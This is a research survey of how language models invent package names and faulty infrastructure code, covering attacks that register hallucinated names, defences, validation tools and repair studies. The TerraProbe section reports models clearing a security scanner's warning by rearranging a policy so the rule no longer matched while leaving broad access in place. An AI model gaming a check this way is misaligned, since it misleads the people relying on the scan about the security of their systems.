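The clearest reports of criminals using invented names concern web domains. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes research by Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 asked models about many brands and collected the web addresses in their answers. In two cases, attackers had registered domains that models had invented, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's.

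That doesn't prove the attackers got the idea from a model. Criminals imitated the addresses of banks and postal services long before language models existed, and a model and a criminal can independently produce the same plausible name.

The best data on packages come from Churilov, who checked 2,282 invented names against the registries in November 2026, about six months after the five models produced them. Someone had registered 25 of the names (1.1%) in the meantime.

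| What Churilov found under the name | Packages |
|---|---|
| Files that Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| Malware that npm had removed | 1 |
| An empty package that the publisher described as a reservation | 1 |
| A package with no code in it | 1 |

So attackers used between one and 23 of these names for malware. Most of the other 22 may well be harmless. Models invent names that sound right for a package, and developers look for such names too. Researchers and security companies also reserve names to keep them from attackers.

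At least 23 of the package names that the models invented had once belonged to malware. Thirteen were on npm, where the registry had replaced the malware with placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages were gone. Many invented names are one character away from a real package, so ordinary typosquatters would have chosen some of the same ones, and the overlap doesn't show that attackers chose the names because of language models. It is still risky for models to keep suggesting these names wherever the registry hasn't blocked them.

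None of these reports identifies a company that installed malware because a model invented a package name. Such cases would be hard to recognise, since an investigator would need to know where the engineer or agent got the name.

### Whether publishing the names attracts attackers

On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent PyPI and the security company Socket a list of the package names that all five models had invented. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed public until November 7. If attackers had found and used the list, they should have registered more of its names than of comparable names that remained private.

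Published names were not noticeably more likely to be registered than unpublished ones. By the corrected count, 1 of the 104 invented names on the list had been registered (1.0%), compared with 24 of 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%). The main comparison, which Churilov had specified before checking the registries, was stricter. It used unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, and compared only names of similar length and frequency. In that comparison, 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished names had been registered.

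The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5. At that level of confidence, the data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 points, but not a smaller one. If publication had tripled the share of registered names from 1% to 3%, the result could easily have looked like this, because only two or three of the 87 names would have had new owners. Churilov calculates that groups of this size could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

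The list also had few known readers. Churilov knows of one public copy and 20 downloads from an open archive. The experiment gives some reassurance about leaks that few people see, but it doesn't show what would happen if a popular website published the names. Churilov's latest version includes no names that an outsider could register.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

A simple defence is to look up every package name in the registry and reject those that aren't there. Six months after the models wrote their answers, this check would still have caught 2,257 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names, or 98.9%.

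But those 2,257 names were harmless, since an unregistered name only causes an error. The check would have accepted the other 25, including the one used for malware, for as long as its package was on npm. So an existence check prevents failed builds but not attacks.

Other defences act when the model writes the name, before installation, during installation, or at the registry. They differ mainly in what they compare the name with. A defence that relies on a current copy of the public registry has the same weakness as the existence check.

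### Restricting the names a model can write

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes it impossible for a model to put an unlisted package in an install command. The system monitors the model's output for install commands. When the model begins a package name, the system blocks every token (a short piece of text) that could not lead to a name on a list of allowed packages.

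If the list contains only `redis` and `requests`, and the model has written `re`, the next letter can only be `d` or `q`. After `redi`, only `s` is possible, and the model can end the name only when it matches a full name on the list. PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so PackMonitor converts the list into a searchable structure in advance and reuses it for every answer.

In tests with five models on two benchmarks, the share of invented packages fell to zero (from 11.6% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, for example). Each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer, and the models did no worse on HumanEval, a common programming benchmark.

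The design guarantees zero invented names, since the model can't write a name that isn't on the list. But a model that was about to invent a name has to choose a real one instead, and that package may do something else. If the list is a fresh copy of PyPI, it also includes any packages attackers have registered there. A list of packages that a company has reviewed would be safer, but someone has to maintain it.

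PackMonitor also needs control over which tokens the model chooses. A company can arrange this when it runs the model on its own machines, but usually not when it uses a commercial model through an API. PackMonitor acts only on install commands, so it would not cover package names in a separate requirements file.

### Retrieval, self-correction and retraining

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that work while a small model is answering, without retraining it. One was retrieval, in which a program searches the registry for packages that suit the task and adds five of them to the prompt. Another was self-correction, in which the model reviews its own answer up to five times. A third was greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token.

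The table shows the average share of recommended packages that did not exist. The average weights the eight models equally, so the starting figure for Python is slightly below the 24.7% for all recommendations combined.

| Language | No defence | Greedy decoding | Self-correction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
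| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| All four | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

Retrieval was the best defence overall, but it made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the npm index or the way they searched it. A team that adopted retrieval because of its average result could therefore end up with more invented packages, so it should measure the effect for each language it uses.

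Greedy decoding only requires changing a setting. It also scored best on a measure of whether the recommended packages suited the task. That measure matters because a defence can lower the invention rate simply by making the model recommend fewer packages. Three more elaborate ways of choosing tokens did not lower the average invention rate.

All the defences did much worse when the prompt contained a made-up package name. Without a defence, Mistral 7B's rate rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. The model tends to accept a name that the user gives it, as an agent might accept one from a faulty `llms.txt` file. Retrieval cut Gemma 3 4B's rate from 77.2% to 11.4% in Python, but only from 90.2% to 82.5% in Ruby.

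The test doesn't show how much larger models, which invent fewer names to begin with, would gain.

Developers can also change the model itself. Spracklen and colleagues trained models further on answers that named only valid packages. According to Liu and colleagues, this lowered the rate of invented package names to 2.66% at best but could make the models noticeably worse at writing code.

Adaptive unlearning, a newer method from Spracklen and other researchers, trains a model to stop producing the package names it tends to invent. It uses the registry to decide which names are invented. Churilov describes a weakness that the method's developers acknowledge. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the registry lists it, so the training treats the malicious name as a correct answer. Churilov's figures suggest that this would affect few names, about 1% in six months, but those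 names matter most. The developers could reduce the risk by using a copy of the registry made before the model generated its answers, or by excluding very new packages.

### Making agents search first

An agent with web access can search for the right project before fetching anything. In the HalluSquatting paper, Cursor's command-line agent chose the correct repository in 93% of runs where it searched first (877 of 939) and 1% of runs where it didn't (4 of 442).

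The agent decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The agent skipped the search in about a third of the runs, so the researchers recommend that developers build the search into the tool that fetches code, so that the agent can't skip it.

Searching doesn't solve every case. When several projects had the same name, the agent searched but still chose the wrong one in about half of the runs. An attacker could also try to make a false project rank well in the search results. For packages, an agent would do better to follow the install instructions on the project's official website than to accept the first similar name in the registry, though the `llms.txt` finding shows that official instructions can be wrong too.

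### Judging a package by its metadata

Once someone has registered an invented name, a detector can check the package's record for warning signs. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) presents a detector that considers a PyPI package's age, its number of releases, and whether its author and summary are filled in. It gives each suspicious package a probability instead of a yes or no, so a team can block packages above one threshold and have a person review those above a lower one.

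The researchers tested the metadata check on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. On ordinary programming tasks, the models invented almost no packages once the researchers allowed for import names that differ from package names. On a second set of prompts, about obscure or imaginary libraries, the metadata check raised ten warnings that an existence check would have missed. All ten came from only two packages, each with a probability of about 30%.

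Hillah and colleagues say they have no evidence that either package is malicious. The test therefore shows that the detector flags new packages with sparse records, but not that it catches attacks. They report that the difference from the existence check is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the metadata check can only add warnings to those of the existence check, so the difference could only go in one direction. The ten warnings also concern just two packages, so they are not ten independent results.

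Such a detector raises false alarms, because every legitimate package is new at first and many small projects never fill in their author details. An attacker can also write a convincing summary and publish several releases, but has to wait for the package to age.

Databases of known malware avoid most false alarms, but they can flag a package only after someone has found and reported it. Neither of the two packages had an entry in OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages.

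### Controls during installation

The controls below were in use before the term "slopsquatting" existed. The case for them rests mainly on how they work, because published tests of defences against invented package names focus on models and detectors.

An approved list limits installation to packages that someone has reviewed. It blocks an invented name even if an attacker has registered it, because the decision doesn't depend on the public registry. However, engineers and agents have to wait for a review whenever they need a new package. Reviewers have to check that the package belongs to the project it appears to come from, because confirming only that it exists adds no protection.

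Companies often enforce the list through an internal mirror, a private server that holds copies of packages. Many mirrors automatically fetch a package from PyPI or npm the first time anyone requests it, so they would fetch an attacker's package too. The mirror has to refuse packages that aren't on the list, and the network has to stop machines from bypassing the mirror. Without that network restriction, a start-up script that runs a plain `pip install` can still download packages from PyPI.

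A lock file records the exact version of every package that a project uses, usually with a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. In a Python requirements file, an entry looks like this:

```text
requests==2.32.3 \
    --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

If the file that `pip` downloads doesn't match the hash, the installation stops. This protects a project if an attacker later replaces a package's file. Pinning the version also keeps out a malicious new release.

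A lock file doesn't protect the project when someone first adds a bad package name. If an attacker has already registered the name an agent adds, the locking tool downloads the attacker's file from the registry and records its hash. Machines that later install from the lock file check their downloads against that hash, so they all install the attacker's file.

Strict use of lock files still helps indirectly. With the `--require-hashes` option, `pip` rejects any package without a recorded hash, and `npm ci` stops if the project's package list and lock file don't match. An agent then can't add a new package to a build without also changing the lock file, and a reviewer can see that change. This benefit disappears if the agent can update the lock file and approve its own work.

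A minimum package age blocks anything published to the registry too recently, in the hope that someone else will discover any malware during the wait. Some package tools have this setting, including pnpm, an alternative to the standard npm program, where it is called `minimumReleaseAge`.

The first company machine installed one of the `llms.txt` test packages within an hour, which a minimum package age of one day would have prevented. But the demonstration package `huggingface-cli` collected its downloads over three months, so a one-week minimum would have stopped only the earliest. An attacker can register an invented name and wait, because models may keep suggesting it for as long as people use those models. A minimum age also delays urgent security fixes unless the team exempts them.

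These controls have to cover every place where infrastructure code installs software. A lock file in a project's repository has no effect on a start-up script that installs packages by name. Installing the packages into an image beforehand is safer, because the build can enforce the lock file. If a bad package gets through, an isolated test account limits what it can reach.

### Prohibited names at the registry

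A registry can protect all its users at once by blocking risky names from registration. Churilov's disclosure gives a rough measure of how many such names existing rules block. Churilov sent PyPI more than 100 names, and PyPI's security team reported that 41 were still open to registration despite its list of prohibited names and its rules for treating similar spellings as the same name. The rules therefore already blocked over 60% of the names. For npm, Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 names.

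Those figures come from the spring of 2026 and the earlier version of the list, which wrongly included some correct import names. They also cover only names that all five models invented. The rules may block a smaller share of other invented names.

Registries can't block every name that a model might invent. Spracklen and colleagues found more than 200,000 invented names with the models of 2024, and some would be reasonable names for future packages. Blocking a short list could still help considerably, because the 104 names that all five newer models invent account for 42% of the mentions in Churilov's data. Someone would have to repeat the measurement as new models come out and share the results with the registries privately.

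For repositories, the HalluSquatting researchers suggest that platforms such as GitHub could forbid two accounts from using the same project name. That would prevent the attack, but it would also disrupt normal work on GitHub, where developers usually keep a project's name when they copy it into their own account to propose changes. Reserving the account names that models most often invent would disrupt fewer people.

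## Schema validation, plans and dry runs

A team can learn a good deal about infrastructure code before creating any resources, but how much depends on what each check compares the code with. Offline validators use saved schemas, while plans and server-side dry runs also use information from the live account or cluster.

| Check | Input | Compares the file with | Example of a catch | Example of a miss |
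|---|---|---|---|---|
| `terraform validate` | Files and provider plugins | Provider schemas | An invented argument | An image ID that no image has |
| cfn-lint | CloudFormation template | Saved AWS schemas and extra rules | An invented property | A login key that doesn't exist |
| kubeconform | Kubernetes manifest | Saved Kubernetes schemas | A field in the wrong place | Two labels that should match but don't |
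| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Manifest and a live cluster | The cluster's own schemas and rules | The mismatched labels | A container image that doesn't exist |
| `terraform plan` | Files, variable values, state and access to the account | Existing resources | A missing value | A server size that the region lacks |
| CloudFormation change set | Template and the current stack | The current stack and some names in the account | A name already in use | A start-up script that fails |
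| Azure what-if | Azure template and access to the account | Existing resources | An unintended change | A region with no free machines |

### Offline schema validation

`terraform validate` needs only the configuration files and the downloaded plugins. According to HashiCorp, it ignores variable values and existing state, so a developer can check a reusable module by itself. For the same reason, in the tests by Vargas and colleagues, it accepted the files with missing values that later failed the plan. `terraform plan` includes the same validation, so for a team that always runs a plan, the separate command is faster but catches no additional errors.

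cfn-lint does a similar job for CloudFormation. It compares a template with the schemas that AWS publishes and adds rules of its own, for example about permitted values. Zhang and colleagues note that most systems that use language models to write infrastructure code stop after a check of this kind.

Kubernetes has no official offline validator. *KEP-2885*, the Kubernetes design proposal for checking fields on the server, calls offline validation desirable but leaves it out of scope. Many teams use separate tools such as kubeconform, which compares a manifest with a saved copy of the Kubernetes schemas. In strict mode, it looks for missing required fields, wrong value types, invalid API groups and unknown fields.

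Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, used kubeconform to test a small model they had trained to write manifests. In the best run, 183 of 200 manifests passed kubeconform and the other static checks. The remaining faults were mainly schema errors, such as when the model sometimes put `volumeMounts`, which attaches storage to a container, in the wrong part of the manifest. The researchers checked everything against Kubernetes 1.30.0 and did not try a server-side dry run, so a real cluster might still reject some of the 183.

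Offline checks for Kubernetes may improve. According to Kubernetes (2026), developers can now write validation rules in a form that the published schemas can include, instead of leaving them in the server's source code. Editors and command-line tools could then apply the rules before sending a request. The developers have not yet converted all the older parts of the API to this form.

### Unknown fields in Kubernetes

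The following lines come from a manifest for a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that keeps a set number of copies of an application running:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  replica: 3
```

The correct field name is `replicas`, and Kubernetes starts one copy if the field is missing. Kubernetes' *API Overview* describes three validation levels, and the level the sender requests determines what happens to the misspelled name.

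With `Ignore`, the server drops the unknown field without a message. The deployment succeeds, and the user has one copy instead of three. `Warn` has the same result, but the server also returns a warning. With `Strict`, the server rejects the request and lists every unknown or duplicate field.

The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, requests `Strict` by default, but a program that calls the API directly gets `Warn` unless it requests something else. A coding agent's Python script may therefore create the Deployment from a manifest that `kubectl` would have rejected. The server sends the warning in a response header, which a script can easily discard.

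A strict check may also have to be run more than once. If the manifest has another fatal error, such as text where a number belongs, the server reports that error but not any unknown fields.

Custom resources, which are object types that a team or software vendor adds to a cluster, make the outcome harder to predict. Each has its own schema, and by default the server drops fields that the schema doesn't define. In KodeKloud's example, a web application object has an undefined field, `color: blue`, which the server drops before the cluster stores the object.

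A custom resource's schema can turn this off for all or part of an object with `x-kubernetes-preserve-unknown-fields`, which is useful when a program needs to accept free-form data. Where it is set, strict validation accepts an invented field and the cluster stores it. Reading the object back doesn't expose the mistake, because the field is still there. Whether the field has any effect depends on the program that uses the object.

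### Server-side dry runs

A server-side dry run sends the manifest to a live cluster, which processes it normally but doesn't store the result. The cluster fills in default values, merges the change with any existing object, and validates the result. It also runs admission controllers, which are programs that can change or reject a request. For example, one might reject a container that has full control of the machine because company policy forbids it. The response shows the object the cluster would have stored.

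`kubectl` also offers a local dry run, which is much weaker. It doesn't contact the server, so it skips the server's validation and the admission controllers (Kubernetes, 2019).

A Deployment finds its pods by their label. In an example from TechTarget, the Deployment looks for the label `nginx-deployment` but gives its pods the label `nginx`. The manifest satisfies the schema because both fields exist and both values are valid strings, but the server rejects it because the two labels have to match.

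A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so it is a good test of whether the sender may create the object. But a team can't let an agent preview changes without giving it permission to make them. A separate test cluster avoids this problem, though its rules and existing objects may differ from those in production.

The dry run stops at the point where the cluster would store the object. According to the documentation for Knative, a system for running applications on Kubernetes, the cluster does not contact outside systems during it or check whether the application becomes ready. If a model names a container image that doesn't exist, the manifest can pass the dry run, and the error appears only when the cluster tries to download the image.

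Dry runs can also reject correct code. `kubectl` sends each object in a file as a separate request. If the file creates a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and then puts an application in it, the dry run of the application fails because the namespace doesn't exist yet. An agent that trusts this error might needlessly change a file that would have deployed.

### Plans and previews of changes

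`terraform plan` is most useful for changes to existing infrastructure. It marks each resource that Terraform would create, update, delete or replace. Replacement is easy to miss in the code, because changing one argument of a database can force Terraform to delete the database and create an empty one. The file is still valid, so the replacement may go unnoticed until someone reads the plan.

A plan can also catch a missing image if the file looks up the image through a data source, as a HashiCorp tutorial does to find an Ubuntu image in AWS. If no image matched, the plan would fail.

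A team should also deploy the same plan it reviewed. HashiCorp describes an option, `-out`, that saves the plan to a file for `terraform apply` to carry out later. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` makes a new one, which may differ from the one the team reviewed. The saved file needs protection because it can contain passwords in plain text. Another option, `-refresh=false`, skips reading the current state of existing resources. This makes planning faster but can make the plan wrong, so saving time is a poor reason for an agent to use it.

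CloudFormation's counterpart is a change set, which lists the changes an updated template would make to a stack. In November 2025, AWS added validation to this step. CloudFormation now checks the syntax of resource properties, looks for names that already exist in the account, and warns if a change would delete a storage bucket that still contains files. The last two checks need information from the account, so cfn-lint can't perform them.

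Azure's what-if command previews changes for templates in Azure's own formats, Bicep and ARM. It compares the template with existing Azure resources and lists what the deployment would create, modify or delete. By default, it also checks whether the user has permission to deploy the resources. Its main weakness is false alarms. For example, if Azure filled in a default value that the template omits, what-if may report that the deployment will delete it. A reviewer who sees many such lines may overlook a real deletion.

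### Zodiac and rules that link resources

Many deployments fail because the code breaks a rule that links two resources and that no schema contains. On Azure, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. Cloud providers document such rules poorly, and developers have traditionally had to add them to checkers by hand.

*Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) introduces Zodiac, a tool that finds these rules automatically for 52 types of Azure resource in Terraform. The researchers extracted about 6,000 usable projects from 26,000 public repositories and searched those projects for patterns using 84 rule templates. One template covers cases where two connected resources always share a setting.

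Zodiac uses two measures to discard weak patterns. For a candidate rule "if X, then Y", they are:

$$\text{confidence} = P(Y \mid X) \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y)}$$

An Azure spot machine, a discounted machine that Azure can take back, must have an eviction policy. Suppose that 98% of spot machines in the collected projects have one, compared with 10% of all machines. The confidence is then 0.98 and the lift is 9.8, which suggests a real connection. If 98% of all machines had the policy, the confidence would be the same but the lift would be 1, and the pattern might only reflect a common habit.

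This search produced about 9,800 candidate rules, and the two measures removed about 5,600. Zodiac also used GPT-4 to fill in limits missing from the projects, such as how many network cards each size of machine can have.

Zodiac then tested the candidate rules by deploying code to Azure. For each rule, it took a project that obeyed the rule, removed everything unnecessary, and deployed the rest. It then changed the trimmed code to break the rule and deployed it again. If the first deployment succeeded and the second failed, Zodiac kept the rule.

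Breaking only one rule at a time is difficult. To test whether a private network can have two gateways, Zodiac has to add a second one. Azure also forbids two gateways in one subnet, so the second gateway needs a new subnet whose addresses don't overlap with the old one's. Zodiac gives all the known and suspected rules to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find the smallest change that breaks the rule being tested. Most tests cost less than a dollar, and the whole testing phase took under three days.

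This left 539 rules. The researchers found that 29 of them (5.4%) were wrong, catching 17 with further automatic tests and 12 by hand, which left 510. One wrong rule required every virtual machine to have a source image. Azure also lets users build a machine from an existing disk, but so few of the collected projects did this that Zodiac never tested the exception.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether existing tools already covered the rules by running several on about 500 files that broke them. `terraform validate` reported an error in 11.74% of the files, and only about a third of those errors concerned a real deployment problem. Checkov flagged 66.34%, but for security issues unrelated to the failure. The researchers had designed the files to break rules that schemas don't contain, so these figures don't mean that `terraform validate` misses 88% of faults in ordinary code. Nearly all the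 errors Nekrasov and colleagues found in GPT-4o's Terraform files were schema conflicts.

People break these rules too. Zodiac found violations in 85 (2.0%) of the projects it had used for testing, and a GitHub search for the three most common violations found them in more than 200 other repositories. Four of the official usage examples for Terraform's Azure provider were also wrong, and the provider's developers corrected them. A model trained on those examples could have learned the mistakes.

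No direct successor appears to have extended the method to AWS or tested it on code written by language models. The rules also need upkeep, since several of the published examples concern Azure's Basic public IP addresses, which Microsoft retired in September 2025.

### Repairs that clear a warning

Language models also repair existing code. A scanner such as Checkov reports a security problem, a model rewrites the file, and the scanner runs again. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, tested how much a clean result on the second scan proves. They collected 96 Terraform repairs from each of three models, 68 for modules from public projects and 28 for modules in which they had planted a fault. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were:

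| Check | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| The targeted warning is gone | 80 of 96 (83.3%) |
| Checkov reports no warnings at all | 10 of 96 (10.4%) |
| `terraform validate` | 87 of 96 (90.6%) |
| `terraform plan` | 38 of 96 (39.6%) |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results. A team that looked only at the targeted warning would have accepted more than twice as many repairs as one that also required a working plan.

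Two of these figures understate the quality of the repairs. The models were told to fix one problem and leave unrelated resources alone, so a file with other problems would fail the full scan even after a perfect repair. The 39.6% partly reflects the test environment, because the plans ran with made-up credentials and no contact with the cloud, and many of the public modules couldn't produce a plan there even before the repair. When Alsaid and colleagues added supporting files, the number of public modules whose plans could be compared before and after the repair rose from 14 to 45 of 68.

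Reviewers then read the repairs for which this comparison was possible. Gemini correctly fixed all 23 of the planted faults in this group, but in 10 of the 14 public modules it removed the warning without solving the problem. GPT-4o did this in 9 of 14 and Claude in 8. The paper calls these repairs "deceptive fixes", although it presents no evidence that the models intended to deceive anyone. In the typical case it describes, a policy granted access to every resource in the account, and the model rearranged the text so that Checkov's rule no longer matched but left the access in place.

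This result is less reliable than it looks. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involve one rule, which the paper identifies as CKV2_AWS_11. Checkov's own list uses that identifier for a rule about logging network traffic, not about permissions, so it is unclear what the models were trying to repair. The reviewers also found no deceptive fixes among 31 repairs from the runs with supporting files. Adding those repairs to the original 14 lowers Gemini's rate from 71% (10 of 14) to 22% (10 of 45).

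Nine of the ten deceptive fixes triggered a new Checkov warning, so comparing full scans from before and after the repair would have caught them. The same comparison would also have flagged 10 of the 23 correct fixes for planted faults.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) counts a repair as successful only if the file is readable, the targeted warning is gone, and no new kind of warning appears. The test set has 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes manifests, all from Checkov's own test suite.

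Every Terraform repair was readable, but only 32% to 50% met all three conditions on the first attempt, depending on the model and the prompt. When the models saw the failed checks and could retry, 68% to 92% did. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to repair a server configuration with an unencrypted disk. It turned off the server's public IP address, a sensible precaution, but left the disk unencrypted.

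The simplest prompt didn't specify which problem to fix, which made such mistakes likely. Yet the models did worse on Terraform when the prompt named the rule and required an answer in JSON. Chauhan suspects that the format caused errors and that the models focused on one resource and overlooked others with the same fault. A repair counts as a failure if any resource in the file still breaks the rule, which may help explain why the success rates are so far below TerraProbe's 83.3%. On the simpler Kubernetes manifests, both Claude models succeeded every time.

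Chauhan's results provide little evidence about whether the repaired files would deploy. A file counts as readable if Checkov can parse it, and the study included neither `terraform validate` nor a plan. A repair that tries to encrypt the disk with a nonexistent argument could therefore count as readable and still fail at deployment.

### What no preview can know

AWS may offer a server size in a region and still refuse a request for it, with the error `InsufficientInstanceCapacity`, because every suitable machine is in use. Spare capacity changes from minute to minute, so even a check made a minute before the request couldn't guarantee a server unless the team had reserved capacity.

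Previews test only some permissions. A Terraform plan mainly reads from the account, so it can succeed for a user who isn't allowed to create anything. Kubernetes dry runs and Azure's what-if do check whether the user is allowed to deploy the resources. But a new application often needs its own permissions, for example to read from a storage bucket, and a mistake in those may not surface until the application tries to open a file.

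Some faults appear only after the cloud has accepted a request. Qiu and colleagues recorded when their rule-breaking files failed during deployment:

| Point of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The provider plugin's own checks, before it contacts Azure | 9.00% |
| Comparison with what already exists in the account | 5.84% |
| Azure's response to the request | 74.94% |
| While Terraform waits for Azure to finish | 7.79% |
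| After Azure reports success | 2.43% |

The failures in the last row produce no error during deployment. For example, an Azure subnet can have only one route table, the list that determines where its traffic goes. If a file attaches two, Azure can accept both requests, and the later one replaces the earlier. Terraform reports success, and the mismatch shows up only when someone compares the deployed network with the file.

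## Giving the model documentation and error messages

Researchers have tried two ways to help models correct files that fail the checks described so far. One gives the model the provider's documentation while it writes, and the other returns the checker's error message and asks for a new version. Using both raised GPT-4o's success rate on IaC-Eval v2 from 41% to 84%. Most of the gain came from fixing faults that a schema check can find, and there is much less evidence that either method helps when a valid file creates the wrong infrastructure.

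### Plain and graph-based retrieval

The AWS provider's documentation is far too long to put in a prompt, so a program has to choose the relevant parts. Nekrasov and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with GPT-4o.

In plain retrieval, the program cuts the documentation into overlapping passages of up to 1,500 characters. A separate model converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's request the same way, and the program adds the five closest passages to the prompt. A passage may describe only part of a resource type, so the five together can still omit a required argument.

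Graph-based retrieval starts with the same search but uses it only to identify resource types. The program then looks up each type in a knowledge graph, a database that links resource types to their arguments, blocks and examples. The program gives the model every required argument and block, the names of the optional arguments, and one example. The prompts averaged 1,462 tokens, against 1,432 in plain retrieval, so the comparison tests how the information is organised rather than how much is provided.

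| What GPT-4o received | Files with a working plan | Share of those that passed the intent check | Files that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Plain retrieval | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Graph-based retrieval | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Graph, with details of relevant optional settings | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| The same, with descriptions written by a model | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
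| The same, with linked resource types added | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 75.3% as the best rate of technical validity, but the results table lists 75.3% as the best method's intent rate and 83.2% as its technical validity.

Plain retrieval brought most of the improvement, cutting factual errors (mainly names that don't exist) from 502 to 136 and omissions from 204 to 44. The graph cut them further, to 61 and 39. Its first version listed optional blocks by name without their contents, so in one case GPT-4o correctly added an optional block called `secondary_artifacts` but left out `artifact_identifier`, which is required inside it. The later versions supply such details when they seem relevant to the request.

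More documentation wasn't always better. The last version in the table also looked up the resource types that the initially retrieved ones refer to, which lengthened the average prompt by almost half, from 2,418 to 3,517 tokens. It solved some complicated requests that every other version failed, but it also led the model to overcomplicate simple ones. When Nekrasov and colleagues compared all the methods together, the differences between the graph versions were not statistically significant.

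These results probably overstate somewhat how well retrieval works. The researchers indexed only the 199 resource types that the benchmark uses, whereas the AWS provider has more than 1,000, and finding the right one would be harder. Even with the smaller index, 70% of the factual errors in ten failed files that the researchers reviewed involved resource types that the search had not identified.

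The share of files with a working plan that also passed the intent check stayed between 73% and 75%. Since many more files had a working plan, the number that had one but failed the check rose from 46 to 94. Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that documentation makes the model a better coder but not a better architect. The flat rate may hide some progress, though, because the extra files presumably came from harder tasks. On the 134 tasks where GPT-4o had a working plan both with and without plain retrieval, it passed the intent check significantly more often with retrieval. Graph-based retrieval showed no such effect.

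### Letting the model search while it writes

A program that retrieves documentation only before a task starts has to predict which parts will be needed. Jouini also tested agents that could search the documentation during the task, for example when a database turned out to need a subnet group.

| Model and help | Pass all checks | Fail validation (of 186) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no help | 41.4% | 76 |
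| GPT-4o, searches documentation | 70.4% | 27 |
| GPT-4o, searches and retries | 84.4% | 8 |
| Qwen 7B, no help | 14.0% | 144 |
| Qwen 7B, documentation chosen in advance | 32.8% | 98 |
| Qwen 7B, searches documentation | 45.7% | 66 |
| Qwen 7B, searches and retries | 62.9% | 43 |

For the small model, searching on request solved 43 tasks that advance retrieval did not, and advance retrieval solved 19 that searching on request did not. The search method mattered less. Searching by meaning, as plain retrieval does, reached 45.7%. Tools that fetch the provider's documentation through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside programs, reached 42.5%, which is not a significant difference.

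GPT-4o with documentation scored higher than the much newer GPT-5.4 did without it (62.4%), although the two margins of error overlap. Jouini did not test GPT-5.4 with documentation, so it is unclear how much documentation would help a stronger model. GPT-5.4 has less room to improve at validation, where it failed only 28 tasks unaided.

In this study, documentation also seemed to help with intent. Of the GPT-4o files that reached a working plan, 81% passed the intent check without documentation and 94% with it. The benchmark's design may explain part of the difference. Some of its rules require a resource to have the label `example`, which is common in Terraform's documentation, so a model that copied from the documentation would pass them more often.

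### Rewriting the instructions

Jouini also tried to improve the small model's standing instructions automatically, using a method called GEPA. A stronger model (here GPT-5.4) reads the error messages from failed attempts and rewrites the instructions to prevent those errors. After 80 trial runs, the instruction "Generate Terraform HCL" had grown to more than 40 lines. One new rule required a cache user's password to have 16 to 128 characters, and another gave the correct block for a monitoring setting in `aws_msk_cluster`.

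The new instructions raised the small model's score from 45.7% to 53.2% on a single attempt with documentation. This gain may overstate the benefit for new tasks, because the score covers all 186 tasks in the benchmark and appears to include some from the optimiser's 124-task training set. At least one rule also looks more like a remembered answer than a general lesson. Under that rule, a database on Lightsail, AWS's simplified hosting service, requires `postgres_12`, but Lightsail also offers MySQL databases.

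A second method, SIMBA, adds worked examples to the prompt instead of rules. It reached 45.2% without documentation search, about the same as the searching agent. But invented properties still caused half of its failures. The only example it selected was a user group with a single argument, from which the model could learn little about the fields of other resources.

### A feedback loop that ends in a deployment

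The second remedy is error feedback. In IaCGen, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for CloudFormation, it works as follows:

1. The model receives a request and writes a template. The system saves both in a conversation history.
2. A format checker, yamllint, reads the template. If it passes, cfn-lint compares it with the schemas, and if it passes that too, the system deploys it to a live AWS account.
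3. At the first failure, the system stops and sends the model feedback. The first two times a template fails at a given stage, the feedback names only the stage. The next four times, it includes the full error message.
4. The model reads the feedback along with the whole history and writes a new template, which goes through all the checks again.
5. The loop ends when a template deploys or the model runs out of attempts.

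Zhang and colleagues measure success with passItr@n, the share of tasks solved by the nth attempt:

$$\text{passItr@}n = \frac{\text{tasks with a correct template at or before attempt } n}{\text{all tasks}}$$

If a model solves one of four tasks at the first attempt and another at the third, its passItr@1 is 25% and its passItr@3 is 50%. The more familiar measure pass@k also allows several attempts, but the model makes each one without feedback from the others.

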